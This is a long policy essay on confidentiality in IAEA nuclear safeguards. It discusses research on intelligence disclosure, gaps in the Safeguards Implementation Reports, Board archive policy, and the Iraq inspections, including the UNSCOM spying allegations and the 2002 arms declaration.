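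In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) test the idea on the IAEA. They compile new data on when governments gave it intelligence and analyse the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They conclude that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The result on sharing fits the theory and supports keeping sources secret. The result on facilities is harder to interpret, because fewer *suspected* facilities might mean that governments built fewer or that they hid them better. But more tips ought to produce more suspicions, so a fall is stronger evidence of less building than it first appears. Carnegie and Carson claimed fewer "nuclear-related transgressions" in the 2017 draft of their article, but worded the published version more carefully.

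It is also hard to separate the effects of the IAEA's 1997 confidentiality regime from those of other changes, because the regime arrived with the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, and only a few years after the Cold War ended. The evidence on sharing is also inherently incomplete. Some of the files in Carnegie and Carson's *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* come from the CIA's public reading room, which contains only what the agency has released.

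Even if the estimates are right, secrecy still gives the governments that supply evidence "a subtle form of influence", as Carnegie and Carson themselves point out. Suppose a government has good evidence against two enemies and two allies, and gives the IAEA only the evidence against its enemies. Although every tip is true, the IAEA investigates only the enemies, and nobody outside can see why. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme, and did not share them.

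Secrecy also makes a bad tip harder to catch, because an accused government can't easily challenge a document it isn't allowed to see. After someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press, Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Intel Inside* about the IAEA's growing use of information from third parties. Hibbs warned that the agency would seriously damage its technical and political credibility if it didn't vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully.

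States that supply intelligence need to protect their sources and methods, mainly from the accused state, for as long as the informant is at risk or the method still works. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the accusation itself, which the accused government normally hears from the IAEA well before the public does. Disclosing a source or method also sometimes does almost no harm to the state that supplied the intelligence. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a country that learns a satellite is watching its nuclear site but can't afford to move the programme underground.

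### Can publicity make things worse?

A government may be willing to fix a problem that inspectors find if it can do so quietly, but once the newspapers report the problem, fixing it looks like surrender. In 1975, for example, Brazil secretly agreed with the United States to cancel an order for German reprocessing plants in exchange for arms and security guarantees, but called off the deal after it leaked to the American press. The IAEA should therefore keep its findings quiet at first.

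That is decent evidence for secrecy during a negotiation, but it is only one case, and the leak revealed a bargain rather than an inspection finding. It justifies delaying publication by weeks or months, but no longer does so if the talks fail or the government is only stalling.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that exposing a nuclear violation can lead other countries to cheat too. A country that learns its neighbour is building a bomb may want one for protection (the "threat" mechanism). A country that isn't threatened may still conclude that everybody cheats and that cheating carries little shame (the "pessimism" mechanism). If nobody can stop the original violation, exposing it may only produce more of them, so a powerful state that wants to preserve the rules would do better to hide it.

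They model this as a game between a possible cheat, a neighbour, and an enforcer that sees what the possible cheat does. Let N be the value the neighbour places on each country that keeps the rules, b the neighbour's benefit from having a bomb, and d the extra security a bomb gives it if the possible cheat has one too. Because N is greater than b but less than b + d, the neighbour arms if it knows the possible cheat has armed, and does not arm if it knows the possible cheat has not.

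The interesting case is when it hears nothing. Let p be the chance that the other country has too little to gain from a bomb to bother, and q the chance that the enforcer can make a cheat back down. Silence then means either that the country is clean or that it is cheating and the enforcer has given up and covered for it. The neighbour stays out only if:

p(N − b) > (1 − p)(1 − q)(b + d − N)

If N = 5, b = 3, d = 4 and q = 0.5, the neighbour trusts the silence as long as p is above 1/3. If the enforcer is weak and q is only 0.1, p has to be above about 0.47. The strategy therefore works only on neighbours who already trust the other country a fair amount, and it works worst when the enforcer is least able to stop cheating.

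Carnegie and Carson tested whether officials behaved this way by using declassified American documents to examine thirteen secret nuclear weapons programmes from the late 1960s onwards. For each programme, they coded whether American officials thought the country would give in, whether they expected other countries to follow, and what they then did with their intelligence.

| What American officials expected | Programmes | What they did |
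|---|---|---|
| The country wouldn't comply, and others might well follow | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Concealed |
| The country wouldn't comply, but others probably wouldn't follow | Brazil, Argentina | Disclosed |
| The country would probably comply | Algeria, Libya, North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Disclosed |

Israel is the most striking example. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and could not be made to give it up. Officials worried that Arab states would seek Soviet protection or their own bombs, and that countries further away would be less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States and Israel reached an understanding that Israel would neither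 test nor announce a weapon. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts, but the US government still did not confirm it.

All thirteen cases match the theory. That result is suspiciously good, and Carnegie and Carson coded the cases themselves, but they acknowledge that several factors could explain the secrecy about Pakistan and that the Algerian information leaked. They exclude Iran because the case is still open, Yugoslavia because key documents are still secret, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other countries did.

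The study supports secrecy less strongly than it first appears to, for two reasons. It shows that American officials believed publicity would spread the bomb and acted on that belief, but not that they were right. It also counts privately telling other governments or an international organisation as "publicity", so some of the information it treats as disclosed may never have reached the public.

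This argument also differs from the others because it calls for hiding the violation itself. The IAEA can withhold a trade secret or an informant's name and still report that a country broke the rules. The secrecy also has no obvious end date, since the danger lasts as long as other countries might react. If the IAEA worked this way, its yearly statement that a country's material remained in peaceful use could mean either that it had or that the IAEA had decided not to say otherwise. Carnegie and Carson note that the mere possibility of concealment can weaken a regime, and that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, may help.

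### Old records, inspection methods and totals

Suppose the imaginary fuel factory filed an inventory in 1985 and closed in 1995. The material is gone, so the inventory wouldn't help a thief. The company has no customers left to lose, and there are no inspections left for publicity to disrupt. None of the arguments for secrecy is a good reason to keep the file closed, unless it contains a useful design or a tip from someone who is still at risk.

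Governments seem to accept this about their own secrets. The US government has now published Kissinger's warning about public knowledge of Israel's bomb in its official record of American foreign policy, so Carnegie and Carson could quote it.

One objection to publishing an old inventory still holds, which is that the state provided it on a promise of secrecy. Iran interprets the 1997 regime as giving states a permanent veto, and it may be right. Breaking old promises might also make governments more careful with new information. That is a reason to ask for consent before releasing old files, and to set an expiry date on the secrecy of new ones before states hand them over. Few governments seem likely to turn inspectors away because a routine inventory might become public in thirty years.

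The six arguments for secrecy mostly concern what states and their spies know, so they apply less well to inspection methods, which belong to the IAEA. A better reason to keep the methods secret is that a cheat could use them to avoid detection. But the most likely cheat is the inspected state, which already knows where the cameras are and when the inspectors came.

Suppose a store holds 100 identical drums, and a government has to empty 8 of them to get enough material for a bomb. If inspectors open 25 drums at random, they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. Publishing the number of drums they will open doesn't change those odds, and it might even deter the government. Publishing which drums they will open would ruin the inspection, but that list only needs to be secret until they have opened them.

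Now suppose the inspectors open only 2 drums. They would catch the theft about 15% of the time, and publishing that number would encourage theft. So secrecy about methods is most useful when the methods are poor, which is also when the public has most reason to know about them. It makes sense to delay publication while the IAEA fixes the problem, but permanent secrecy would also protect the agency from embarrassment.

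None of these reasons applies to a general account of how the IAEA reaches its conclusions. Hibbs complained in 2012 that specialists had been quietly changing the safeguards system for a decade without explaining the changes to the public, or even to the IAEA's member states. In 2014 the IAEA gave its members about sixty pages of explanation, most of which would probably be of little use to someone trying to build a bomb.

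The case for keeping totals secret is even weaker. A competitor or a thief learns nothing from the number of samples that laboratories analysed late, or the share of inspections that met their goals, once the IAEA has added up the figures for many countries. The IAEA could also publish how many intelligence tips it received in a year and how many proved correct, without naming any source or target. In a study commissioned by NPEC, an American research group, Patrick Roberts of Virginia Tech recommended that the IAEA develop clearer performance metrics.

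A total can still reveal one country's information if it covers too few countries. If only one country has a certain type of plant, the worldwide figure for that type is that country's figure. If the IAEA publishes a total for ten countries and another for nine of them, anyone can subtract to find the tenth country's figure. Statistical offices routinely deal with these problems by merging small groups, and the IAEA could do the same.

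## Can outsiders tell whether inspections work?

When the IAEA reports no indication of diversion in a country, either nobody has diverted anything or the inspectors have missed it, as they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. An outsider can't judge how reassuring that finding is without knowing how good the inspections were.

Suppose one country in a hundred is secretly diverting material. If inspectors catch 90% of these cases, a clean result cuts the chance that a particular country is cheating from 1% to about 0.1%. If they catch only 20%, the chance is still about 0.8%. The IAEA would publish the same sentence about the country in both cases.

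The yearly Safeguards Implementation Report contains the best evidence on how well the inspections go, but the public normally gets only its first two sections, the Safeguards Statement and the background to that statement.

### Two versions of the report for 2019

The 2019 report is useful for comparison because its full and public versions are both online. The full text is dated 29 April 2020, and Arms Control Law's *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2020) announced on 12 May that a friend had given the blog a copy. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) has more than 90 pages, and the Director General asked the Board to release sections A and B, which are the first 21 pages. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) contains the same request.

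The IAEA also published a fact sheet with worldwide totals for 2019. The middle column below covers the fact sheet and the two released sections.

| Subject | What the public got | What the restricted sections add |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | The conclusion for each state, by name | Notes on particular sites, such as the 83% of material at Fukushima that inspectors had managed to verify again since the accident |
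| Missing declarations | 19 states had yet to send a first inventory or a first Additional Protocol declaration | 23 states with an Additional Protocol sent no declarations under it in 2019, and 18 had significant delays |
| Access | A general mention of problems | 3 states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities, and 5 more failed to provide timely access or support |
| Choice of inspectors | Nothing specific | About a fifth of states restricted or delayed the approval of inspectors |
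| Quality of measurements | A general mention of technical problems | 21 accounting areas showed bias, poor measurements or poor bookkeeping |
| Field visits | 2,953 worldwide | Figures by state, including 432 inspections in Iran, 279 in Japan and 246 in Canada |
| Cost | €142.9 million from the regular budget | Estimates by state, including €20.3 million for Japan and €18.2 million for Iran |
| Voluntary funding | €20.2 million spent | The United States provided 68% of the voluntary money allotted that year |
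| Laboratory speed | Numbers of samples | A median of 113 days from taking a uranium sample to the final evaluation, and 139 days for environmental samples |
| Share of inspection goals met | No figure | No figure |

The public gets a fair idea of the workload. For example, Davenport (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, reports that the IAEA carried out 2,179 inspections in 183 states. But this count measures only effort, since a badly planned inspection adds as much to the total as a good one.

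The 21 accounting areas are probably the most interesting item in the restricted part. In these areas, the differences between recorded and measured stock, or between shippers' and receivers' figures, were statistically significant or consistently in one direction. A site like the imaginary fuel factory missing 200 kilograms could be one of them. The IAEA evaluated 85 such areas in 2019, so if both figures count the same kind of area, about a quarter had these discrepancies.

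The IAEA nevertheless found no indication of diversion at any of them. That finding may well be right, since a badly calibrated scale would produce the same pattern. But someone who read only the published sections would not know that the question had come up.

The three states that kept inspectors out of rooms or buildings claimed that those areas contained no nuclear material, which is what the IAEA wanted to check. The IAEA settled one of the cases during the year and made progress on the others. Even the full report does not name the three states, so Board members could not tell from it whether any of them was among the 69 for which the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use.

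### The 2012 report leaks

When the Board met on 3 June 2013, the governors' papers included the report for 2012. According to Hibbs (2013), in *Safeguards in the Spotlight*, somebody leaked it to wire reporters within a day, and Bloomberg and Reuters ran stories on it that week. Hibbs wrote that in a normal year the Board takes note of the report, which is then filed away.

The reporters focused on the finding that 71 states had not given timely answers to IAEA requests for information or clarification. On Twitter, this became a claim that nearly half the world's countries were not complying. One tweet called it bias that Iran alone had received 11% of the inspections when 45% of IAEA members were delinquent too. Another compared the 1,356 days that inspectors had spent in Iran with the 180 in France. That comparison shows very little, because France is a nuclear-weapon state, where the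 IAEA inspects only the facilities it selects from a list that France offers.

Hibbs found that nearly all of the 71 were developing countries with few declared nuclear activities, and none had an advanced nuclear fuel industry. He concluded that many of them didn't understand their obligations, didn't give them priority or couldn't afford to meet them. He also admitted that he had added to the confusion by telling Reuters that states always try "to see what they can get away with".

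Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, was more worried. He singled out states that had significant nuclear activities and no Additional Protocol, and whose accounting reports had arrived more than forty days late. Brazil had sent more than 180 late reports (18% of its total), Egypt 20 (4%), Thailand 16 (81%), and Syria two (100%).

The treatment of inspectors troubled Goldschmidt most. Several states had delayed their access, limited their activities, or restricted or refused environmental sampling. He pointed out that inspectors had met this kind of obstruction in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, all of which the IAEA later found in non-compliance.

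A state that obstructs inspectors deserves a closer look, but honest states may obstruct them too. In 2019, eight states restricted access or failed to provide it properly, and the IAEA saw no proliferation concern in any of them. If obstruction is that common, most of the states responsible are probably not hiding a weapons programme.

Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA to name states that deliberately delayed access or sampling without good reason. He thought it could even name a state in the public part if the state's problems might point to undeclared material.

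A single leak doesn't seem to have shamed many governments into filing their declarations. In 2012, 22 states with an Additional Protocol sent no declarations, and 16 of them had never sent one. The IAEA's figures for 2019 were 23 and 16. The leak doesn't seem to have done much damage either. Neither Hibbs nor Goldschmidt reported harm to a plant or an inspection, though both wrote within a month of the leak.

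### Did the inspections meet their goals?

Neither version of the 2019 report gives the share of inspection goals that the IAEA met, though the restricted version used to include it. Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's Department of Safeguards and so knew the reports well, traced the figure's disappearance in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017).

In 2000 the IAEA measured its work at each facility against two goals. The quantity goal required inspectors to check enough to conclude that nobody had taken a significant quantity of material during the accounting period. The timeliness goal required them to check often enough to rule out an abrupt diversion during the year.

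| Report for | Information on goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Separate results for quantity and timeliness | Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 6 of 9 enrichment plants |
| 2010 | One combined figure for objectives met | In the states with the most favourable conclusions, inspectors met their objectives at 23 of 31 conversion and fuel plants |
| 2015 | None | Only counts of facilities, inspections and inspectors' days |

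The 2000 report also gave results for the 276 facilities with material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of them, partly met it at 7%, and did not meet it at the remaining 14 or so.

Heinonen stressed that missing a goal is not evidence of diversion. A camera might have failed, for example. The IAEA investigated each missed goal and described the reasons in the 2000 report without identifying the facility or the country. Confidentiality is therefore a weak excuse for dropping the figures, particularly from a report that was already restricted.

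A better explanation is that the IAEA changed how it plans inspections. It used to apply the same criteria to every facility of a given type, so a percentage meant roughly the same thing everywhere. It then began setting objectives country by country, and a country could score well because its objectives were easy. Heinonen accepted that this explained some of the change. But the IAEA's guidelines still required minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, and it could have kept publishing how often inspectors met them.

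The facility tables for 2019, like those for 2015, list inspections and inspectors' days but have no column for objectives met. The IAEA was developing performance targets at the time and had tested them internally for seven states. Releasing the full report would therefore help outsiders a good deal, but it would no longer show them whether inspections work, which the 2000 report came closest to showing.

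### The Board's papers and the archives

Much of the resistance to releasing the report seems to have come from the Board. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, told a meeting in Washington in March 2015 that the Secretariat had made "numerous proposals" to the Board to release it, and that she personally agreed. McIntosh and Burr report her remark in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, an investigation published that April by the National Security Archive, an American group that collects declassified documents.

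The Board published no minutes of its meetings, so it is hard to find out why it refused. People with experience at the IAEA gave McIntosh and Burr several reasons why Board documents in general stayed closed. The Secretariat was cautious and short of staff, there was concern that outsiders would misunderstand technical work, and member states could ask to keep information about themselves confidential. Henry Sokolski, who heads the research group NPEC, told them more bluntly that "the members rule" and don't want much shared.

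A shortage of staff explains little about why the yearly report is withheld, since it is already finished when it goes to the Board. The worry about misunderstanding is more reasonable, given what happened on Twitter in 2013. But those readers were relying on news stories about a leaked document, with no official explanation, and Hibbs could correct them because he had seen the report himself. Confidentiality could justify removing some entries about particular states, but not a worldwide count of late declarations.

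In 1996 the Board adopted a policy on releasing its papers, but it never published the policy. An official told McIntosh and Burr that the policy was to release "most" Board documents on request after two years. They also obtained the Secretariat's proposal of February 1996, which may differ from what the Board adopted.

The proposal would have opened documents two years after the end of the year in which they were issued. It made exceptions for closed sessions, documents with a legal obstacle to release, and anything else the Board specified. The yearly Safeguards Implementation Report was also an exception, so it would have stayed closed even if everyone had followed the policy.

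Under the proposal, most papers issued up to the end of 2012 would have been open by January 2015. Instead, the Board had released very few documents in nineteen years, apart from reports on Iran, and even records from more than thirty years earlier were still closed. When the two researchers asked the IAEA whether it had a disclosure policy, it took about four months to tell them that their question was with a committee.

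The archives in Vienna were not much easier to use. They held more than five kilometres of records, but a researcher could visit for only five consecutive days a month. The Safeguards Department's files were off limits, and the IAEA had no regular procedure for reviewing old secret documents. The historian Jacob Hamblin complained that the agency would not release a document until every country mentioned in it agreed, which in practice kept it secret forever.

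Historians got around this by visiting other archives. The IAEA sends Board documents to all its member states and doesn't control what they do with them. Historians found a record of a 1958 Board meeting in the British National Archives and a 1967 staff memorandum in the American archives. The memorandum estimated that inspecting every nuclear facility in the countries without nuclear weapons would take 75 inspectors by 1969.

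The American archives even had the text of an IAEA report on a July 1975 inspection, which the US embassy in Taiwan sent to Washington by telegram in December 1976. Cameras at the Taiwan Research Reactor had failed, so inspectors had to take extensive radiation measurements of the used fuel to check that the operators had run the reactor as they claimed. The IAEA replaced the cameras with closed-circuit television. Outsiders need this sort of detail to judge an inspection, because it shows what went wrong and what the inspectors did about it. Anyone could read the telegram in the United States while the safeguards files in Vienna were closed.

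The US government once wanted more of this to be public. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials worried that people were losing confidence in safeguards, although the reactor India had used was not covered by them. In a draft message, the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested that the IAEA publish detailed data on what it did at particular facilities, while protecting commercial secrets. American diplomats in Vienna were still pursuing the idea in December 1975, apparently without success.

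The treatment of the yearly report doesn't seem to have changed much since 2015. For 2018 and 2019 the Director General asked the Board to release only the opening sections, and for 2024 the public again got the statement and its background, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Board discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. However, a blog has put the full reports for 2018 and 2019 online. McIntosh and Burr's description of the archives is more than ten years old, so the rules for visitors may have changed.

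### Inspections planned country by country

Member states have also complained that they are told too little. Their main dispute with the Secretariat was over the switch from common criteria to what the IAEA calls state-level approaches.

To plan inspections this way, IAEA staff first work out the routes a particular country could take to get material for a bomb, such as taking declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. They then estimate how long each step would take, decide which routes matter most, set technical objectives for detecting them, and choose inspections that would meet those objectives. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no undeclared activities, it can inspect the declared plants less often.

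The newer approach should put inspectors where they are most useful, but it also gives the Secretariat more discretion. Two governments with similar plants could expect similar inspections under common criteria, but now one might get more inspections than the other and have no easy way to tell whether the reason was technical or political.

The IAEA's figures for 2019 show how hard it is to judge from outside whether inspections work. The Netherlands had 8 facilities and 53 inspections, while Sweden had 16 facilities and 34 inspections. One innocent explanation is that the Netherlands has an enrichment plant, which needs closer attention than a power reactor. But the tables list the inspections without the objectives behind them. The IAEA consults each government about its approach to that country, so the Dutch government can ask about the approach to the Netherlands but can't compare it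 with the one for Sweden.

In August 2014 the Secretariat answered member states' doubts about the method with a long explanatory document. That month Rockwood attributed the "suspicion and distrust" directed at the Secretariat to a perceived lack of transparency. She thought the main remedy was to teach people the history of safeguards.

The explanation seems to have satisfied most members, at least officially. By the end of 2019, 131 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had their own approaches, and they held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements. According to an August 2025 IAEA report, a General Conference resolution had welcomed the clarifications. In 2019 the Secretariat also began a two-year project to make the method more consistent by standardising how staff analyse the routes and set priorities. That suggests the critics' concern about uneven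 treatment had some basis, though it doesn't show that anyone was treated unfairly.

### Who checks the IAEA?

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue, with some justification, that the public doesn't need to check the inspectors because the Board, auditors and outside experts already do. However, these groups see very different things.

The Board gets the full yearly report and can question the Director General about it. The argument over state-level approaches showed that the Board has power. But the report for 2019 gave the cost of safeguards in Japan, €20.3 million, and did not include whether inspectors had met their goals there. The Board's members are also governments, many of which the IAEA inspects. A government that sends its declarations late or rejects inspectors has little reason to want the details published.

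Most of the people who can see the files work for the IAEA. In 2019 the Department of Safeguards did four internal quality audits, and staff reviewed 21 of the yearly inspection plans. Teams from the department also reviewed colleagues' evaluations of five states. The IAEA completed evaluations of 183 states that year, so reviewing them all at that rate would take more than 36 years. These reviews can catch mistakes that no outsider could see, but the reviewers answer to the department's managers, and the public doesn't see what they found.

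Outside experts sit on the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. In 2019 the group discussed performance targets and ways to improve the evaluation of states, which are the right subjects. It sent two reports to the Director General, who was free to reject the advice.

An external auditor examines the IAEA's accounts and reports to the member states. The audit can show whether the IAEA spent its money as the members authorised, but not whether an inspector would have noticed an empty drum.

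That leaves national parliaments, which answer to the public and can question the ministers whose diplomats sit on the Board. In principle, a member of parliament could have asked in 2020 what the IAEA was doing about the 21 accounting areas with suspect measurements, but she would have known to ask only because a blog had posted the report.

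## What was hidden, leaked and published about Iraq?

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but it still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered inspectors to eliminate the country's banned weapons. That September, they seized documents showing how large the nuclear programme was, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a report from January 2003.

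### How did inspectors miss a weapons programme?

Confidentiality probably did little to hide Iraq's secret nuclear work, because the inspectors had never seen it. If the IAEA had published every inspection report on Iraq in 1989, readers would have learned only about the buildings inspectors had visited.

The better explanation is where the inspectors looked. In a booklet from about 2002, the IAEA wrote that safeguards had focused mainly on what states declared, and that routine access was generally limited to certain "strategic points" in declared facilities.

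The law was only partly to blame for this. When the IAEA overhauled safeguards after Iraq, it separated the measures it could already use from those that needed new legal authority, which became the Additional Protocol. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) lists environmental sampling and the collection of open-source information in the first group. So inspectors could probably have looked harder before 1991. Secrecy may have shielded them from criticism, because outsiders couldn't see how they spent their time. But the model agreement was public, and any specialist could have noticed how much inspections depended on the state's own list.

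Secrecy by American officials may have mattered more than the IAEA's confidentiality rules. Carnegie and Carson count Iraq's programme before 1990 among those that these officials chose to conceal, and the IAEA's rules had nothing to do with that choice.

Governments did not respond to the failure by making safeguards more public. In June 1996 the Board supported giving inspectors more information and access, but also wanted strict confidentiality for "the entire verification process".

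The inspectors the Security Council sent to Iraq published far more than the IAEA does under an ordinary safeguards agreement. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a separate body that answered to the Council, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In January 1999 UNSCOM's chairman sent the Council two reports that fill about 280 pages of a public UN document, *Letter dated 25 January 1999 from the Executive Chairman* (Butler, 1999). The reports included tallies of Iraq's banned weapons and an annex on how Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM's work, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry later noted.

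By 2003 there were also daily press statements. The IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2003) for 14 March names the site where inspectors had supervised the destruction of four missiles that day, and gives a running total of 65. The IAEA's yearly safeguards statement gives no comparable detail for any country. However, the Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country. A government that can still refuse an Additional Protocol would be unlikely to accept this much publicity.

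### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq complained for years, apparently correctly, that hostile governments were using UNSCOM to spy on it. UNSCOM and the United States replied, also apparently correctly, that Iraq was hiding weapons, which made intrusive inspections necessary.

On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that US intelligence had listened to Saddam Hussein's security forces with the inspectors' help. The *Washington Post* article (Gellman, 1999) relied partly on confidants of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. The *Boston Globe* article was titled *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999). On 2 March the *Post* described a separate operation that American agencies had hidden from UNSCOM's chairmen (Gellman, 1999).

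| | Radio scanners | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces | Microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their units |
| Value to UNSCOM | Showed how Iraq hid banned weapons | None, according to one of its inspectors |
| Who at UNSCOM knew | The chairman, his deputy and some inspectors | Neither chairman, though the CIA reportedly told their American deputy |
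| US government's response | Confirmed it in January 1999 | Refused to confirm or deny it |

The scanners were UNSCOM's own idea. The fullest account is a *Washington Post* article of 8 January that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, suggested carrying commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the missions in 1996. The recordings then went to Israel, Britain or the United States for decoding. They came back too late to help inspectors catch anyone moving weapons, but they showed how the Iraqis moved them.

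In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent everything to its National Security Agency (NSA). Washington allowed only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy to see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and so controlled how much of UNSCOM's own evidence the commission's leaders could read. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

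The camera operation was much harder to defend. UNSCOM had video cameras at distant Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary military messages. American officials told him they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and they thought discovery was unlikely.

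They may have been too optimistic about avoiding discovery. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted his message and, in May 1997, asked the NSA for an explanation, which it apparently never got. So two foreign governments had reason to suspect American eavesdropping almost two years before newspapers reported it.

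Ekeus didn't believe the story about the antennas, because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart. His objection is reasonable, but the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials.

The way the radio story came out is an example of selective disclosure, in which whoever controls a secret releases only chosen parts of it. In autumn 1998 the *Post* had agreed to leave out the sources and methods, because officials said that publishing them would damage national security. In January, when officials wanted to show that the operation had been proper, they released many of the same details themselves. A reader could reasonably suspect that officials changed their minds about the risk because the details had become useful to the government, although other newspapers may already have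 done the damage by then.

Annan couldn't settle the matter either. On 6 January, he said that he had only rumours and that neither he nor his staff could see classified American intelligence (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). A day later, his spokesman told reporters that the latest articles tended to make the charges more credible (United Nations, 1999).

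UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the stories did not end the inspections. But they did help bring about the end of UNSCOM itself. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that UNSCOM's credibility "may have been fatally undermined", and Russia was calling for its abolition. In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The panel also wanted the relationship with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute.

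The Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), partly because of the spying allegations. Under the new rules, according to the Iraq Inquiry, governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return, and inspectors would work directly for the UN instead of being on loan from their governments.

The one-way rule deals with inspectors who pass on what they see, but it would not stop a technician with a hidden antenna, who already intends to break the rules. The change in hiring probably matters more, because the people who built the camera relays were on loan from the US government. Neither reform addressed partial transcripts, since governments could still choose which intelligence to hand over.

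The accusations were against UNSCOM and the United States, but some of the suspicion extended to the IAEA, a separate organisation. When the BBC made allegations about UNSCOM's field office in Bahrain, the IAEA joined UNSCOM in rejecting them, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Rejects Allegations of BBC Against UNSCOM Field Office in Bahrain* (1999).

In 2002 the media watchdog FAIR complained that leading American newspapers were describing the spying as an allegation by Saddam Hussein, although they had reported it as fact in 1999.

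### Who could read Iraq's 12,000 pages?

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Security Council resolution 1441, which also required Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes. Iraq submitted the declaration on 7 December. It had 11,807 pages, about 2,400 of them on the nuclear programme, according to Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration*.

All 15 members of the Council were supposed to get copies of Iraq's arms declaration at the same time, after inspectors had removed anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Instead, American representatives took the only complete copy from the inspectors' New York offices on 8 December and sent it to Washington (MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier*, 2002). Colombia, which held the Council's presidency, had decided that members with the expertise to assess the proliferation risks could have the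 full text, which in practice meant the five permanent members, all of which had nuclear weapons (UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members*, 2002). Annan called the American move "unfortunate", while the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said his country had performed "a technical service".

Preston reported in the *New York Times* that most of the other ten members agreed to wait, some very reluctantly. They received an edited version on 17 and 18 December. The IAEA had edited the nuclear part and UNMOVIC the rest.

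In a briefing to the Council, the IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, the agency listed what it had taken out:

- information about weapons technology or how to turn nuclear material into a weapon
- descriptions of Iraq's own attempts to develop that technology or sensitive equipment for making the material
- anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it

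This was a strong case for secrecy, even though Iraq had handed over the information willingly. The objection is that the Council let its permanent members compare the declaration with their own intelligence for more than a week before the other members saw any of it.

Reports differ on how much the ten members received. RFE/RL (2002) put the edited version at 3,000 pages in total, while Dawn reported 2,000 nuclear pages and 3,500 others. If Dawn was right, the ten members got about 83% of the nuclear pages but only about 37% of the rest. Page counts are a crude measure, since UNMOVIC could have left out long annexes for harmless reasons. Still, the IAEA called its own editing "minimal", which seems fair on Dawn's figures.

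Syria, one of the ten, had objected to the arrangement from the start. Its ambassador attended the Council's closed meeting on the declaration but did not participate, because he could not evaluate a document he had seen only in part (UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*, 2002). After the same meeting, the British ambassador said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had left things out. Syria could not fully check this claim, and newspaper readers could not check either ambassador's position against the text.

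The editors also blacked out the names of foreign companies and people, apparently in a hurry. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told a reporter that removing suppliers' names depended on the Council's agreement (Rizvi, 2002, *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report*). But that same month the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* published lists of German and American companies that it said were in the uncut declaration.

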